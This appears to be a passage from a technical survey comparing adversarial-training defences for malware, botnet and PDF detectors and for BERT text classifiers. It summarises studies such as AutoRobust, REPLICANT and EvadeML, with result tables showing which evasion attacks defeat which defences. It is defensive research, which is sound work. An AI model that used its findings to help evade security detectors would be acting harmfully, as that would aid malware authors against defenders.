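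They then rotated each digit by 20 degrees before running the gradient attack. Rotation alone caused less than 5% error, but combining it with the gradient attack reduced the accuracy of both networks to 65%. Flipping five random pixels as well reduced it to below 50%. People can still read these digits easily, so the attacks count as successes even though they fall outside the set of perturbations that PGD training covered.

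*AT-GAN* (2019) describes a generator that learns to produce adversarial images directly, with no limit on pixel changes, and reports that adversarially trained networks had little robustness to it. Like Dunn and colleagues' generator, it can produce images that are not close to any real one, so the first-order claim does not apply. A developer could add rotated digits or generated images to the training data, but Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether anyone can list every kind of change in advance.

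## Which defence works when an attack must leave a working program or valid traffic?

For malware detectors, retraining on feasible changes has usually protected better against feasible attacks than training on PGD examples. However, PGD training completely stopped one feasible attack on botnet detectors, and PDF malware detectors retrained on one feasible attack often failed against others.

### A commercial antivirus model

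The detector that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hardened with AutoRobust is a neural network from a widely known commercial antivirus product. Its input is a report of a program's behaviour, which lists, for example, the files the program wrote and the system functions it looked up. The data came from 26,200 Windows programs, of which 8,600 were harmless and 17,600 were malware from three families.

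At each turn, the attack policy chose whether to add or replace an entry, which of 13 categories to change, and how to generate the new text. It could not replace the names of system functions, since that might break the program. The limits of 1,000 and 2,000 changes were generous, because an average report has about 1,000 entries.

After 15 rounds of hardening, the researchers trained one more policy from scratch and ran it on programs set aside for testing. The table gives its success rates.

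| Training | 1,000 changes | 2,000 changes | Accuracy on unaltered programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Policy-based, 15 rounds | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

Ten changes were often enough to fool the undefended network. Gradient-based training barely helped. Attacks on the network trained this way succeeded slightly less often with 2,000 changes than with 1,000. That difference must be noise, because a policy allowed 2,000 changes can do everything that a policy allowed 1,000 can. On a second version of the network, which identifies the malware's family, new policies succeeded at least 99.5% of the time after gradient-based training and at most 0.5% of the time after policy-based retraining.

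Gradient-based training updated more often than AutoRobust, which replaced its policy only 15 times, but this evidently did not make up for training on the wrong changes. However, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues don't report the limit or the number of steps for their gradient attack, so weak settings may explain part of the gap.

The final test also favours policy-based retraining, because the test policy was a new attacker of the same kind, with the same list of changes as the policies used in training. Its failure sets only an upper limit on robustness, as Theorem 4.1 implies. *REPLICANT* examines whether such a detector resists other attack methods for Android malware.

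The hardened network seemed to rely on better evidence. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues used a tool that finds the smallest part of a report that leads to nearly the same classification. At first, these parts contained a disproportionate number of file names, which an attacker can change freely. Over the 15 rounds, file names became less important and executed commands became more important. In the version that identifies families, the names of system functions became the most important category, and the only one in which the policy could not replace entries.

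### Botnet traffic, malware and text

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether quickly generated, infeasible examples could replace feasible ones. PGD took 0.002 seconds to alter one malware example, while AIMED, an attack that edits real Windows programs, took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, 1,500 examples take 3 seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

They hardened classifiers in three domains and tested each one against a feasible attack. The table gives robust accuracy.

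| Classifier | Feasible attack | No defence | Trained on infeasible examples | Trained on the feasible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0% | 100% (PGD) | 100% |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% (PGD) | 100% |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% (PGD) | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 76.83% (PGD) | 95.24% |
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% (DeepWordBug) | 17.72% |
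| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.2% (DeepWordBug) | 43.21% |
| News topics | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% (DeepWordBug) | 26.14% |

The botnet detectors are neural networks that read summaries of network traffic. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) explains that arbitrary changes to these summaries are often impossible because some features constrain others. For example, packet counts constrain bytes per packet. The FENCE attack changes the feature with the largest gradient, then adjusts the features that depend on it. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that all of FENCE's examples obeyed the constraints they checked, while none of PGD's did.

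PGD training still gave complete or nearly complete protection; the figure is 99.70% in another passage of the paper. Neris is the most informative case because FENCE always fooled the undefended detector. PGD training also harmed performance on ordinary traffic less than FENCE training did. For Virut, the chance that the detector scores a random botnet example above a random normal one fell from 79.96% to 78.75% after PGD training and to 71.91% after FENCE training.

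For malware, PGD training raised robust accuracy by only 0.58 percentage points, compared with 18.99 for retraining on AIMED's examples. Both attacks started from the same 1,500 malware files, and using 6,000 for PGD made no difference. AIMED uses a genetic algorithm to search for edits to each file and does not learn a reusable policy, so the experiment shows the value of feasible examples but did not test learned policies.

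Neither text attack uses gradients. DeepWordBug changes characters, producing misspellings that a spelling checker would catch, while TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. Training on DeepWordBug gave between 12% and 31% of the improvement from training on TextFooler, so robustness partly carried over. Training on DeepWordBug for four times as many passes did not close the gap.

### The direction and size of the changes

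To explain these differences, Dyrmishi and colleagues compared where the attacks move an input. For each original, they calculated the cosine similarity between the infeasible change and the feasible one. This is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They also measured size, which they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

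*D* is the distance between two inputs, *x̂* is the altered version of *x*, and *x*ⁿⁿ is the nearest original input that the classifier correctly places in the attacker's target class. For malware, an aggressiveness of 1 means that the altered file is as far from the original as the nearest correctly classified harmless file is.

| Domain | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, infeasible attack | Aggressiveness, feasible attack |
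|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 0.88 to 0.97 | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.09 to 0.54 |
| Text | 0.89 to 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 |

On botnet traffic, PGD and FENCE moved inputs in nearly the same direction. For Neris, both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, PGD's changes were tiny and in a different direction from AIMED's. A few extreme files probably inflate AIMED's average change, since the standard deviation appears to be about 629, but the directions still differ.

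The direction and size of the attacks' changes cannot fully explain the results. The text attacks matched closely on both measures, yet protection was only partial. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that TextFooler's examples were more widely spread, so DeepWordBug's examples missed many of the places that TextFooler's reached. On two of the three botnets, FENCE's changes were about four times as large as PGD's, yet PGD training stopped all the FENCE attacks.

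It may matter more whether the feasible changes fall inside the set that the defender trained on. PGD and FENCE had the same overall limit, so a network that resisted everything within PGD's limit would also resist FENCE. AIMED's changes went far beyond that limit, and PGD training did not guarantee resistance to changes of that size.

### Was the substitute network to blame?

The malware detector that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested was a random forest, which has no usable gradients. They therefore trained a separate neural network on the same files, ran PGD on that network, and used the resulting examples to retrain the forest once. For botnet traffic, PGD ran directly on the network being trained, and the examples were recomputed throughout training. The weak result on malware could therefore come from a poor match between the two models, or from not updating the examples, rather than from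 infeasible changes.

The same study has some evidence against the first explanation. It also retrained the forest on examples from MoEvA2, a genetic algorithm that works on the feature vector and needs no gradients. Robust accuracy was 75.75% when MoEvA2 obeyed known constraints on the features and 75.35% when it ignored them, both slightly below the undefended forest's 76.25%. So infeasible examples did not improve robustness even when PGD did not generate them. Obeying the constraints was not enough because MoEvA2 changed only features related to byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed many features that record which system functions a program imports.

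Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) test this more directly in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*. Their detector turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network, which they update regularly as malware changes. PGD could attack this network directly and recompute its changes for every batch. The feasible attack, MalGuise, uses the detector's score to guide changes to the program's code that don't affect what the program does.

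The table compares two of their defences, with results averaged over five monthly updates. PGD could change each pixel by up to 8 on a 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | PGD success rate | MalGuise success rate | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise examples from recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

Neither kind of training carried over to MalGuise. The PGD-trained detector in the table did slightly better than the undefended one, but across six versions of PGD training the attack's success rate ranged from 10.2% to 15.0%, with no consistent improvement. Li, Akil and Bertino attribute this failure to the shape of the changes, since PGD makes a small change to every pixel while MalGuise changes a few places in the file. Neither a substitute network nor infrequent updating can explain it.

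MalGuise was already a weak attack on this detector, which left little room to measure an improvement. The researchers also attacked only malware that all nine detectors in their comparison had caught, so the test files were the easiest to recognise. But training on MalGuise more than halved the attack's success rate, so an improvement was possible.

### Android detectors that gradient training did protect

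In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) dispute the idea that the task determines whether adversarial training works. They trained Android malware detectors against PGD and JSMA, two gradient attacks that did not have to keep the app working. They then tested the detectors against two attacks that did have to keep it working, PK-Greedy with full knowledge of the detector and EvadeDroid with no knowledge of its internals.

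They first dealt with a common source of exaggeration. An evaluator usually limits how much the test attack can change, and this alone makes any detector look more robust. To isolate the benefit of training, they calculated

$$R_{AT} = R_h - (R_{v1} - R_{v2})$$

where *R_h* is the hardened detector's robust accuracy under the limited attack. The undefended detector's robust accuracy is *R_v1* under the same limited attack and *R_v2* with no limit. Suppose these three figures are 60%, 35% and 10%. The limit accounts for 25 points, so the benefit credited to training is 35% instead of 60%.

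After this correction, training against JSMA still gave more than 50% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy in 12 of 20 neural networks that used Drebin's many yes-or-no features. Each network was trained with a different limit on the number of changed features. With RAMDA, which has far fewer features, 18 of 20 networks exceeded 50%. Bostani and colleagues suggest that training can find more of the vulnerable regions when there are fewer features to search. They also gave the test attacks the same limits as the training attacks, so the feasible changes were no larger than those the detectors had trained on.

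Stronger training examples did not reliably work better. PGD produced examples that the detectors misclassified with more confidence, but on one of the two datasets, JSMA training did better in 137 of 240 comparisons. PGD training also harmed simple detectors more. With the largest limit, it lowered a linear detector's F1 score on unaltered apps from 86.1% to 72.6%. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

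These results make it hard to say that gradient-based training fails on malware in general. They do not contradict AutoRobust's results, because the detectors, features and permitted changes all differ. Training can cover a short list of yes-or-no features much more easily than a report to which an attacker can add a thousand entries.

### PDF malware and the cost of training on one attack

The tests so far favour feasible training because they use the same feasible attack that was used for training. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* by testing PDF malware detectors against several other attacks.

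Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, record which structural paths appear in a PDF's internal tree of objects. A third detector, PDFRate, uses content, such as keyword counts and information about the file. One of its two versions uses the actual numbers, and the other records only whether each is zero.

The researchers hardened each detector in two ways. The first used EvadeML, a feasible attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and runs the results to check that they are still malicious. The second used an attack on the feature vector *x*, which starts from a malicious file's features *x_M* and looks for the smallest value of

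$$Q(x) = f(x) + \lambda\sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2$$

A high score *f*(*x*) means the detector rates the file as malicious. The second term penalises each change but sets no hard limit. With λ = 0.005, changing 100 yes-or-no features adds a penalty of 0.5, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the score by more than that. Because most features are yes-or-no values, the researchers used a search that changes one feature at a time instead of following gradients.

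Both methods retrained the detector in rounds and kept all earlier examples, following a version of Li and Vorobeychik's framework. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files on which a new run of EvadeML failed.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML | Retrained on the feature-level attack | Feature-level attack with conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
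| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, actual numbers | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not defined |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | No retraining needed | 100% | 100% |

On the two detectors that use structure, ordinary feature-level training helped a lot, but much less than training on EvadeML. On PDFRate, it worked at least as well as training on EvadeML. So the choice of features mattered, as Bostani and colleagues also found for Android apps. The results in the last column come from a small change to the feature-level attack.

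### Conserved features

A feature is conserved if changing it alone would break the malicious behaviour. For example, if an attack depends on a script that runs when someone opens a PDF, the file has to keep the entry that starts the script. The author's name is not conserved, even if malicious files usually lack one, because an attacker can easily add it.

Tong and colleagues found these features automatically:

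1. Delete each object from a malicious PDF in turn and run the file in an isolated environment. If the file is still malicious, the matching feature is not conserved.
2. Replace each remaining candidate with an object from a harmless PDF and run the file again. Drop the feature if the malicious behaviour survives.
3. Combine the results from many files. Drop any feature that was dispensable in at least three times as many files as needed it, along with the features that depend on it.

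This left 8 conserved features out of 6,087 for SL2013, 7 out of 961 for Hidost and 4 out of 135 for the yes-or-no version of PDFRate. The researchers then repeated feature-level training without letting the attack change the conserved features.

Training against a weaker attack can produce a better defence. Suppose malicious PDFs contain a script and no author, while harmless ones have an author and no script. An unrestricted feature-level attack removes the script and adds an author, which makes the feature vector identical to a harmless file's, but the developer still labels it malware. Training on this example pushes the detector towards flagging harmless files and away from relying on the script. If the attack has to keep the script, the altered example has both a script and an author, and the detector learns to rely on the script.

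Ordinary statistics would not have found the same set of conserved features. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear version of SL2013 on only its eight most useful features, just three were conserved. Some conserved features, such as the entry for a PDF's pages, are also common in harmless files. A detector that used only the eight conserved features resisted EvadeML every time, but it missed 11% of ordinary malware at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 4% of harmless files.

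Choosing the features by hand also gave mixed results. When the attack had to preserve only the features that involve JavaScript, robustness to EvadeML was 100% for SL2013 but 53% for Hidost.

### Five attacks that were not used in training

Tong and colleagues then tested the hardened detectors against five more attacks, although not every attack suited every detector. The detectors that had trained on EvadeML were often fragile:

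- MalGAN, the network that only adds features, reduced their robustness to 0% in most cases. Feature-level training with conserved features gave 100% on all three detectors that use yes-or-no features.
- Mimicry+, which makes a malicious PDF resemble harmless ones, evaded most of the defences of the EvadeML-trained PDFRate. Feature-level training held up.
- A custom attack disguised keywords so that PDFRate's software could not read them. Robustness was 30% after training on EvadeML and 100% after feature-level training, both for the version that uses actual numbers.

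The failure against MalGAN is especially useful evidence because EvadeML can add objects, as MalGAN does, and can also delete and swap them, which MalGAN cannot. But a feasible attack tries only some of the changes available to it, and the detectors had learned from the examples that EvadeML happened to find.

Conserved features alone were not a sufficient defence. The custom attack hid them from PDFRate, so a detector that used only those features had 0% robustness. The yes-or-no version that used conserved features only as a rule during training still had 98% robustness, because it had learned to use other evidence. Another attack, reverse mimicry, puts malicious code into harmless PDFs and can place the script in a path that SL2013 and Hidost do not record. It still evaded the detectors to some extent after feature-level training, and retraining cannot teach a detector to use information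 it does not receive.

To save time, Tong and colleagues ran EvadeML on only 40 malicious files per round, whereas their general procedure attacks all 5,586 malicious files in the training data. The broader protection from feature-level training may therefore come partly from the larger number of examples. Feature-level training also caught less ordinary malware when the detector had to keep false alarms very low, although preserving the conserved features reduced this loss.

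The result should not count as evidence for gradient-based training, because the feature-level attack used no gradients and the researchers updated it once a round, as they did with EvadeML. Its advantage probably came from being able to change thousands of features in almost any combination while preserving the few that mattered most to the malware.

### Matching the training to the attacker

PGD training is a reasonable first choice when the detector has usable gradients and the feasible changes are small enough for it to resist without losing too much accuracy. Developers can check this by running a feasible attack on a few files and measuring how far, and in which direction, the features move. If training on a small batch of infeasible examples does not help, Dyrmishi and colleagues advise against generating more.

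When feasible changes are large or irregular, training on them directly is likely to work better. AutoRobust is the clearest example. This training leaves a model exposed to anything a real attacker can do that the list of permitted changes omits. It may also leave the model exposed to permitted changes that the training attack rarely uses, as EvadeML's example suggests.

Feature-level training with conserved features suits detectors that use yes-or-no features and face attackers who may switch tools. It requires a reliable test of whether an altered file is still malicious. Tong and colleagues left open how to define conserved features for continuous values, such as the number of bytes in a network connection.

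Another option is to build the restriction into the detector. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that attackers can change almost any feature of a file by adding useless content. A monotonic detector can make this useless to the attacker, because its score never falls when a feature increases. For instance, adding harmless functions to a program doesn't help if the detector only counts suspicious ones. The paper proves that any robust detector can be split into a feature mapping followed by a monotonic detector, so the choice of features is part of the defence.

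Another option, proposed by Li, Akil and Bertino, is to run a PGD-trained detector alongside one trained on MalGuise and flag any file that either classifies as malicious. An attacker would have to evade both detectors with the same file. But if each detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, the pair could wrongly flag up to 2%. The researchers have not yet tested the combination.

Training on feasible changes can produce a broad defence. Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, built an attack that finds valid network traffic under several assumptions about what the attacker can do, and retrained classifiers on its output in rounds. They report that this improved robustness by 52.7% without lowering accuracy, and that the benefit extended to attackers not considered in training. Covering several kinds of attacker may explain this, since the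 PDF detectors that failed were trained on only one kind.

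## Does training against a learned policy protect against a different attack method?

Android malware detectors trained against a learned policy also resisted a quite different attack fairly well, but detectors trained against that other attack often remained vulnerable to the policy. *REPLICANT*, by Shae McFadden, Ilias Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, tested both defences on seven detectors. The protection held only while the attacker had the same list of edits as the defender.

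### Two attackers with the same edits

The other attack is APG, which Pierazzi and colleagues designed and Bostani and colleagues call PK-Greedy. It is a different attack from PGD. APG makes only feasible changes, adding whole pieces of code taken from harmless apps. For each app it attacks, it ranks the pieces by how much each would lower the detector's malware score, then adds them in that order until the detector classifies the app as harmless. It carries no information from one app to the next.

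McFadden and colleagues gave APG and the learned policy the same 3,143 pieces of code and full access to the detector. Both attacks ran against the newly retrained detector in each round, so neither the capability set nor the update frequency can explain a difference between the two defences. The experiment compared a learned policy with a separate search for each app and did not include gradient-based adversarial training.

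The hardening ran for 15 rounds, as in AutoRobust by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, with a new policy in each round. McFadden and colleagues saved every distinct app that evaded the detector while the policy was still learning, and doubled the policy's training after every five rounds so that it would keep finding new examples. APG has no learning phase, so they saved the examples it found as it attacked each app.

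The seven detectors all used the Drebin features. They were a linear classifier (SVM), a version with limits on its weights (SecSVM), a random forest, three neural networks (DeepDrebin, RAMDA and HCC) and DRMD, which learned to classify by reinforcement learning. The researchers ran every experiment with ten random seeds and two training years, and tested on malware from the two years after training.

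They attacked only malware that every detector caught before any changes. This makes comparisons between detectors fair, but it leaves out a lot of malware. Undefended detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022 and 86.6% from 2023. The success rates below therefore apply to the malware that was easiest to recognise.

### The crossed results

The table shows how often each attack succeeded after 15 rounds. The policies in the test were new ones, trained against the hardened detectors.

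| Detector | Policy-trained, new policy attacks | Policy-trained, APG attacks | APG-trained, new policy attacks | APG-trained, APG attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| SecSVM | 8.9% | 9.3% | 48.4% | 49.3% |
| Random forest | 1.9% | 3.7% | 77.4% | 7.8% |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| RAMDA | 16.0% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 19.6% |
| HCC | 18.2% | 51.2% | 25.7% | 46.6% |
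| DRMD | 7.6% | 8.8% | 86.4% | 12.2% |
| Average | 9.9% | 16.3% | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, training against the learned policy protected detectors better than training against APG did, whether the attacker used the policy or APG. For most detectors, switching the attack from the policy to APG raised the attacker's success rate by less than two percentage points.

The averages for APG training combine two kinds of failure. The clearest cases of robustness not carrying over are the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD, where the training worked against APG but new policies still succeeded at least 77% of the time. On the SVM, APG training failed even against APG. Without the SVM, the average attack success rates on APG-trained detectors are 56.2% for new policies and 24.9% for APG, still well above those for policy training.

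HCC and DeepDrebin are exceptions. APG did slightly better against the policy-trained versions of these two detectors than against the APG-trained ones (51.2% vs. 46.6% for HCC, and 17.2% vs. 13.6% for DeepDrebin). The confidence intervals overlap, so the differences may be noise. But there is no sign on either detector that policy training protects better against APG than APG training does, and on DeepDrebin the protection from APG training carried over to the policy with no loss.

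The HCC results also show the risk of testing with only one attack. A new policy evaded the policy-trained version only 18.2% of the time, but APG evaded it more than half the time with the same edits. If we take the more successful attack for each detector, the average success rate is 16.6% after policy training and 65.7% after APG training. An attacker who could choose the better attack for each app might succeed even more often.

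### The cost on unaltered apps

Policy training initially lowered F1 scores on unaltered apps more than APG training did. In the first month after training, the average score was 80.4 for undefended detectors, 77.3 after APG training and 74.8 after policy training. With policy training, SecSVM's score fell the most, from 78.7 to 60.8, while DeepDrebin's did not fall.

Over three years the order reversed, with average F1 at 26.7 without a defence, 27.8 after APG training and 29.5 after policy training. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered apps helped the detectors recognise later malware by acting as extra malware variants. The gain is small, though, and a detector with an F1 below 30 is of little use without regular updates.

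### Do more varied examples explain the gap?

McFadden and colleagues attribute the result to the variety of the training examples. APG always makes the same choices for a given app and detector, so its examples in each round use only a small part of the available edits. A policy that is still learning tries many sequences of edits, so training on its examples covers more of the ways to evade the detector.

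Suppose, for example, that a detector gives an app a malware score of 3 and flags any app with a score above 0. Four pieces of code would lower the score by 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.1. APG adds the first two, which brings the score to −0.5, and stops. But the app would also evade detection with the first piece and either the third or the fourth, or with the last three together. A learning policy might find all four combinations, so the detector would train on each of them.

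Earlier results on PDFs and text fit this explanation. EvadeML also searches separately for each file, and PDF detectors trained on its examples remained vulnerable to MalGAN. In text experiments by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the attack that gave better protection also produced more varied examples. For positive film reviews, the total distance of these examples from their average was 71.7% greater than for the other attack.

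The closest evidence comes from Android apps. Bostani and colleagues trained neural networks on several attacks, altering half of the malware each time so that no attack had the advantage of more examples. EvadeDroid, one of the attacks, tries pieces of code in random order and keeps those that lower the malware score. The table gives the robust accuracy gained from training. The permitted number of changes differs between some rows, so comparisons within a row are the most reliable.

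| Trained on | Features | Against PK-Greedy (APG) | Against EvadeDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PK-Greedy (APG) | Drebin | 63.6% | 0.3% |
| PGD | Drebin | 32.6% | 27.6% |
| JSMA | Drebin | 59.3% | 48.4% |
| EvadeDroid | Drebin | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| PK-Greedy (APG) | RAMDA | 63.2% | 31.0% |
| EvadeDroid | RAMDA | 86.0% | 84.8% |

On the Drebin features, training on the greedy attack gave good protection against that attack and almost none against EvadeDroid. Training on either gradient attack, JSMA or PGD, protected much better against EvadeDroid, and the first three rows share the same limit on changes. This supports the idea that greedy examples are narrow, but it also suggests that broader examples don't require a learned policy. JSMA and PGD could make infeasible changes, which may have given them a wider range. Nobody has yet compared training on these attacks with training on a learned policy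 for the same Android detectors.

### Number, computation and randomness

*REPLICANT* does not measure how varied either set of examples was, and several other differences between the two defences could have produced the same results.

The first is the number of examples. With training doubled every five rounds, the policies produced 52,455 distinct examples over 15 rounds, about three-quarters of them in the first five. There is no matching count for APG. In the four-piece example above, the more varied attacker also produced four times as many examples, so a comparison must fix the number of examples to separate the two explanations.

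By a rough estimate, the policies found many more examples than APG. The dataset holds 224,965 apps from four years, about 10% of them malware, and each detector trained on half of one year's apps. If the years are of similar size, each detector trained on about 2,800 malicious apps. The policies found 16,209 examples in the first round, or nearly six per malicious app if the figure is an average per run. APG would have found at most one per app if it stopped at its first success.

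More examples often help. Bostani and colleagues found that neural networks often became more robust as a larger share of the training malware was altered. But Dyrmishi and colleagues saw no further improvement when they quadrupled the number of examples from the narrower text attack. Extra examples probably help more when they differ from those the classifier has already seen.

On the same estimate, the extra examples would also raise malware's share of the training set from about 10% to nearly 70% by the last round. A detector trained on this mix may become more likely to label any app malware, which makes it harder to evade but causes more false alarms. The modest drop in F1 limits how large this effect can have been on average, but SecSVM's 18-point drop could reflect a large increase in false alarms.

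It is harder to tell which attack used more computation per round. At the standard setting, training a policy takes 25,000 attempts (50 updates of 500 each), with up to 100 edits per attempt. APG attacks each app only once per round, but it may have to score thousands of pieces of code to rank them.

Randomness alone is unlikely to explain the result with the Drebin features. In Bostani and colleagues' results for EvadeDroid, training against random search worked very well with the RAMDA features, which are few and dense, but poorly with the much larger Drebin set. Random choices may rarely reach the changes that matter in a large space. A learning policy also makes random choices, but these shift towards edits that have lowered the score before.

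APG may also be too weak an attack on some detectors. McFadden and colleagues ran separate tests in which attackers saw only the target's labels and prepared on a surrogate of the same type. APG succeeded 65.8% of the time against the random forest, 64.5% against RAMDA and 25.2% against DRMD, while the learned policy succeeded at least 90% of the time against each. On the other four detectors, APG reached at least 94.5%. The three detectors with the lower APG rates are the same three on which APG training worked against APG but failed against the policy. This pattern is consistent with APG missing many of their weaknesses, which training on APG therefore cannot correct. A weak attack does not explain the SVM result, because APG evaded the SVM almost every time and training on the results still had no effect.

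### A control that would separate the explanations

To test one explanation at a time, an experimenter could train the same detectors against each of several attacks while holding constant the number of examples per malicious app, the number of times the attack can query the detector, and the trained detector's false-alarm rate.

| Compare | With | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|---|
| All of the policy's examples | The same examples cut to one per app | The number of examples matters |
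| Examples saved while the policy learns | The same number from the finished policy | Saving early attempts matters |
| Ordinary APG | APG that chooses at random among its best edits | Variety helps even without learning |
| Randomised APG | A learned policy | Learning adds something beyond variety |

The first comparison is an intentional exception to the rule about equal numbers. For the others, the experimenter should also measure variety directly, for instance by the average distance between examples made from the same app. Another useful measure, from Bostani and colleagues, is how often training and a later attack change the same features. They found frequent overlap when training on EvadeDroid carried over to the greedy attack.

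The tests should also include a third attack. In the crossed results, each defence faced one attack it had trained on and one it had not, so the comparison depends on how strong the two attacks are. EvadeDroid would be new to both defences. McFadden and colleagues had already adapted it to their list of edits, but tested it only on undefended detectors.

### When the attacker gets more edits

The crossed tests changed the attacker's method but not the pieces of code available to it. McFadden and colleagues varied those pieces in a separate test. They hardened detectors using only half of the pieces and attacked them with the same half, then added a tenth of the full list at a time until the attacker had all of it.

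| Training | New policy, half the edits | New policy, all the edits | APG, half the edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 8.7% | 91.3% | 14.6% |
| APG | 49.5% | 96.1% | 26.6% |

Policy training remained the better defence against new policies at every step, but its lead shrank from about 41 percentage points to 5. Against APG, the two defences became about equally robust as the list grew.

The added edits were just more pieces of harmless code of the same general type, but they raised the success rate of new policies from 8.7% to 91.3%. Changing the attack method from a policy to APG, with the full list of edits available to both sides, had raised the average only from 9.9% to 16.3%. An incomplete list of edits was therefore a much bigger weakness than an unfamiliar search method.

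One possible reason is that training moves the weakness elsewhere. Suppose a detector treats features *u* and *v* as signs of a harmless app and subtracts 2 from the malware score for each. The defender's edits can add *u* but not *v*. Training on malware with *u* added teaches the detector to ignore *u*, and it may start to subtract 4 for *v* to keep recognising harmless apps. An attacker who adds *v* would then lower the score by 4 instead of 2.

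Li, Akil and Bertino found that their PGD and MalGuise defences for Windows malware did not reliably protect against each other's attacks. They conclude that robustness is a property of a model paired with a threat, not of the model alone.

Adding code cannot lower a monotonic detector's malware score. The Android edits all add code, so such a detector would stop them all without needing a full list of the edits. But Pierazzi and colleagues cite a monotonic detector for Windows malware that caught 13% less malware on average and raised many false alarms. They also point out that an attacker might instead put a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app.

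### Keeping detectors up to date

Developers have to update malware detectors because both malware and harmless apps change. One common method is active learning, in which the developer labels the apps the detector is least certain about and retrains the detector on them. McFadden and colleagues did this every month with 400 apps and checked whether hardened detectors stayed robust.

They also proposed robust active learning, which adds one round of policy training to each detector update. A new policy attacks the malware collected since the last update, and the examples that evade the detector are added to the new training data. The table gives averages over three years. Unlike the label-only policy, the full-access policy used the detector's scores.

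| Detector | F1 on unaltered apps | Success of old full-access policy | Success of old label-only policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Policy training, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Policy training, then active learning | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Policy training, then robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

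Ordinary monthly updates weakened the hardened detectors. After the updates began, an old attack policy that had almost never succeeded evaded the detectors about a fifth of the time, even though it had not adapted to the changes. Robust active learning avoided most of this damage and kept nearly all the benefit of updating.

The 0.6% is much weaker evidence that the updated detectors are robust. The policies in these tests were fixed, so the figure doesn't show how the detectors would fare against policies trained to evade them. *REPLICANT* does not specify which version of the detector the policies had trained against, but it was probably the undefended one, since they evaded undefended detectors 99.9% of the time and hardened ones 0.1%. In the crossed results, policies trained against hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. There is no such figure for robust active learning, and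 its 0.6% should be compared with the 0.1% that the same policies achieved before any updates.

*More Is Never Less* (2026) describes a more demanding test for Android detectors that also update every month. It runs five attacks against each month's version, because any update may change the detector's robustness. In a separate test, an attacker alters all new malware with APG before it reaches the active-learning process, so the detector has to learn from altered apps. An equivalent test for robust active learning would train a new policy against each month's detector for long enough to find any weaknesses the latest update had introduced.

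## Which defence generalises for text classifiers?

Gradient-based training can protect a text classifier against word swaps that were absent from its training, but only if the training searches widely enough around each text. Retraining on one attack's examples often protects mainly against that attack. Detectors of AI-written text trained against a constantly changing attacker have resisted some unfamiliar attacks well, but at least one of them misses most AI text when set to keep false alarms rare.

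### Words have no small changes

A language model first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector. Gradient-based training can shift these vectors slightly, as PGD shifts pixels, but the shifted vectors almost never correspond to real words. An attacker has to produce actual text, by swapping words, misspelling them or rewriting sentences.

Malware detectors have a similar gap between feature vectors and working programs. But synonyms are points in the same space as the original words, so a classifier that resists every shift up to a given size also resists any synonym swap within that distance. Suppose "good" has the vector (1.0, 0.5) and "decent" has (0.7, 0.1), so the distance between them is 0.5. Training with a limit of 0.1 does not cover this swap, but a limit of 0.6 does. If the limit applies to the whole text, the distances combine as the square root of the sum of their squares,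 so nine swaps of this size need a limit of 1.5.

A wide limit may also include words that change the meaning. If "poor" has the vector (0.4, 1.3), it is 1.0 away from "good", and training with a limit of 1.5 would push a film-review classifier to treat the two words alike. Rewritten sentences are harder to cover, because adding one word near the start moves every later word to a new position.

### Widening the search

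In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on BERT, a 2018 language model, which classified news stories by topic (AG News) and film reviews by sentiment (IMDB). The TextFooler and TextBugger attacks chose replacement words from lists of similar words, while BERT-Attack got them from a language model. The attacks could change at most 30% of the words in a news story and 10% in a review, and an automatic measure had to rate the new text as close in meaning to the original.

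The table gives accuracy under attack, which counts texts that the classifier got wrong before the attack as failures.

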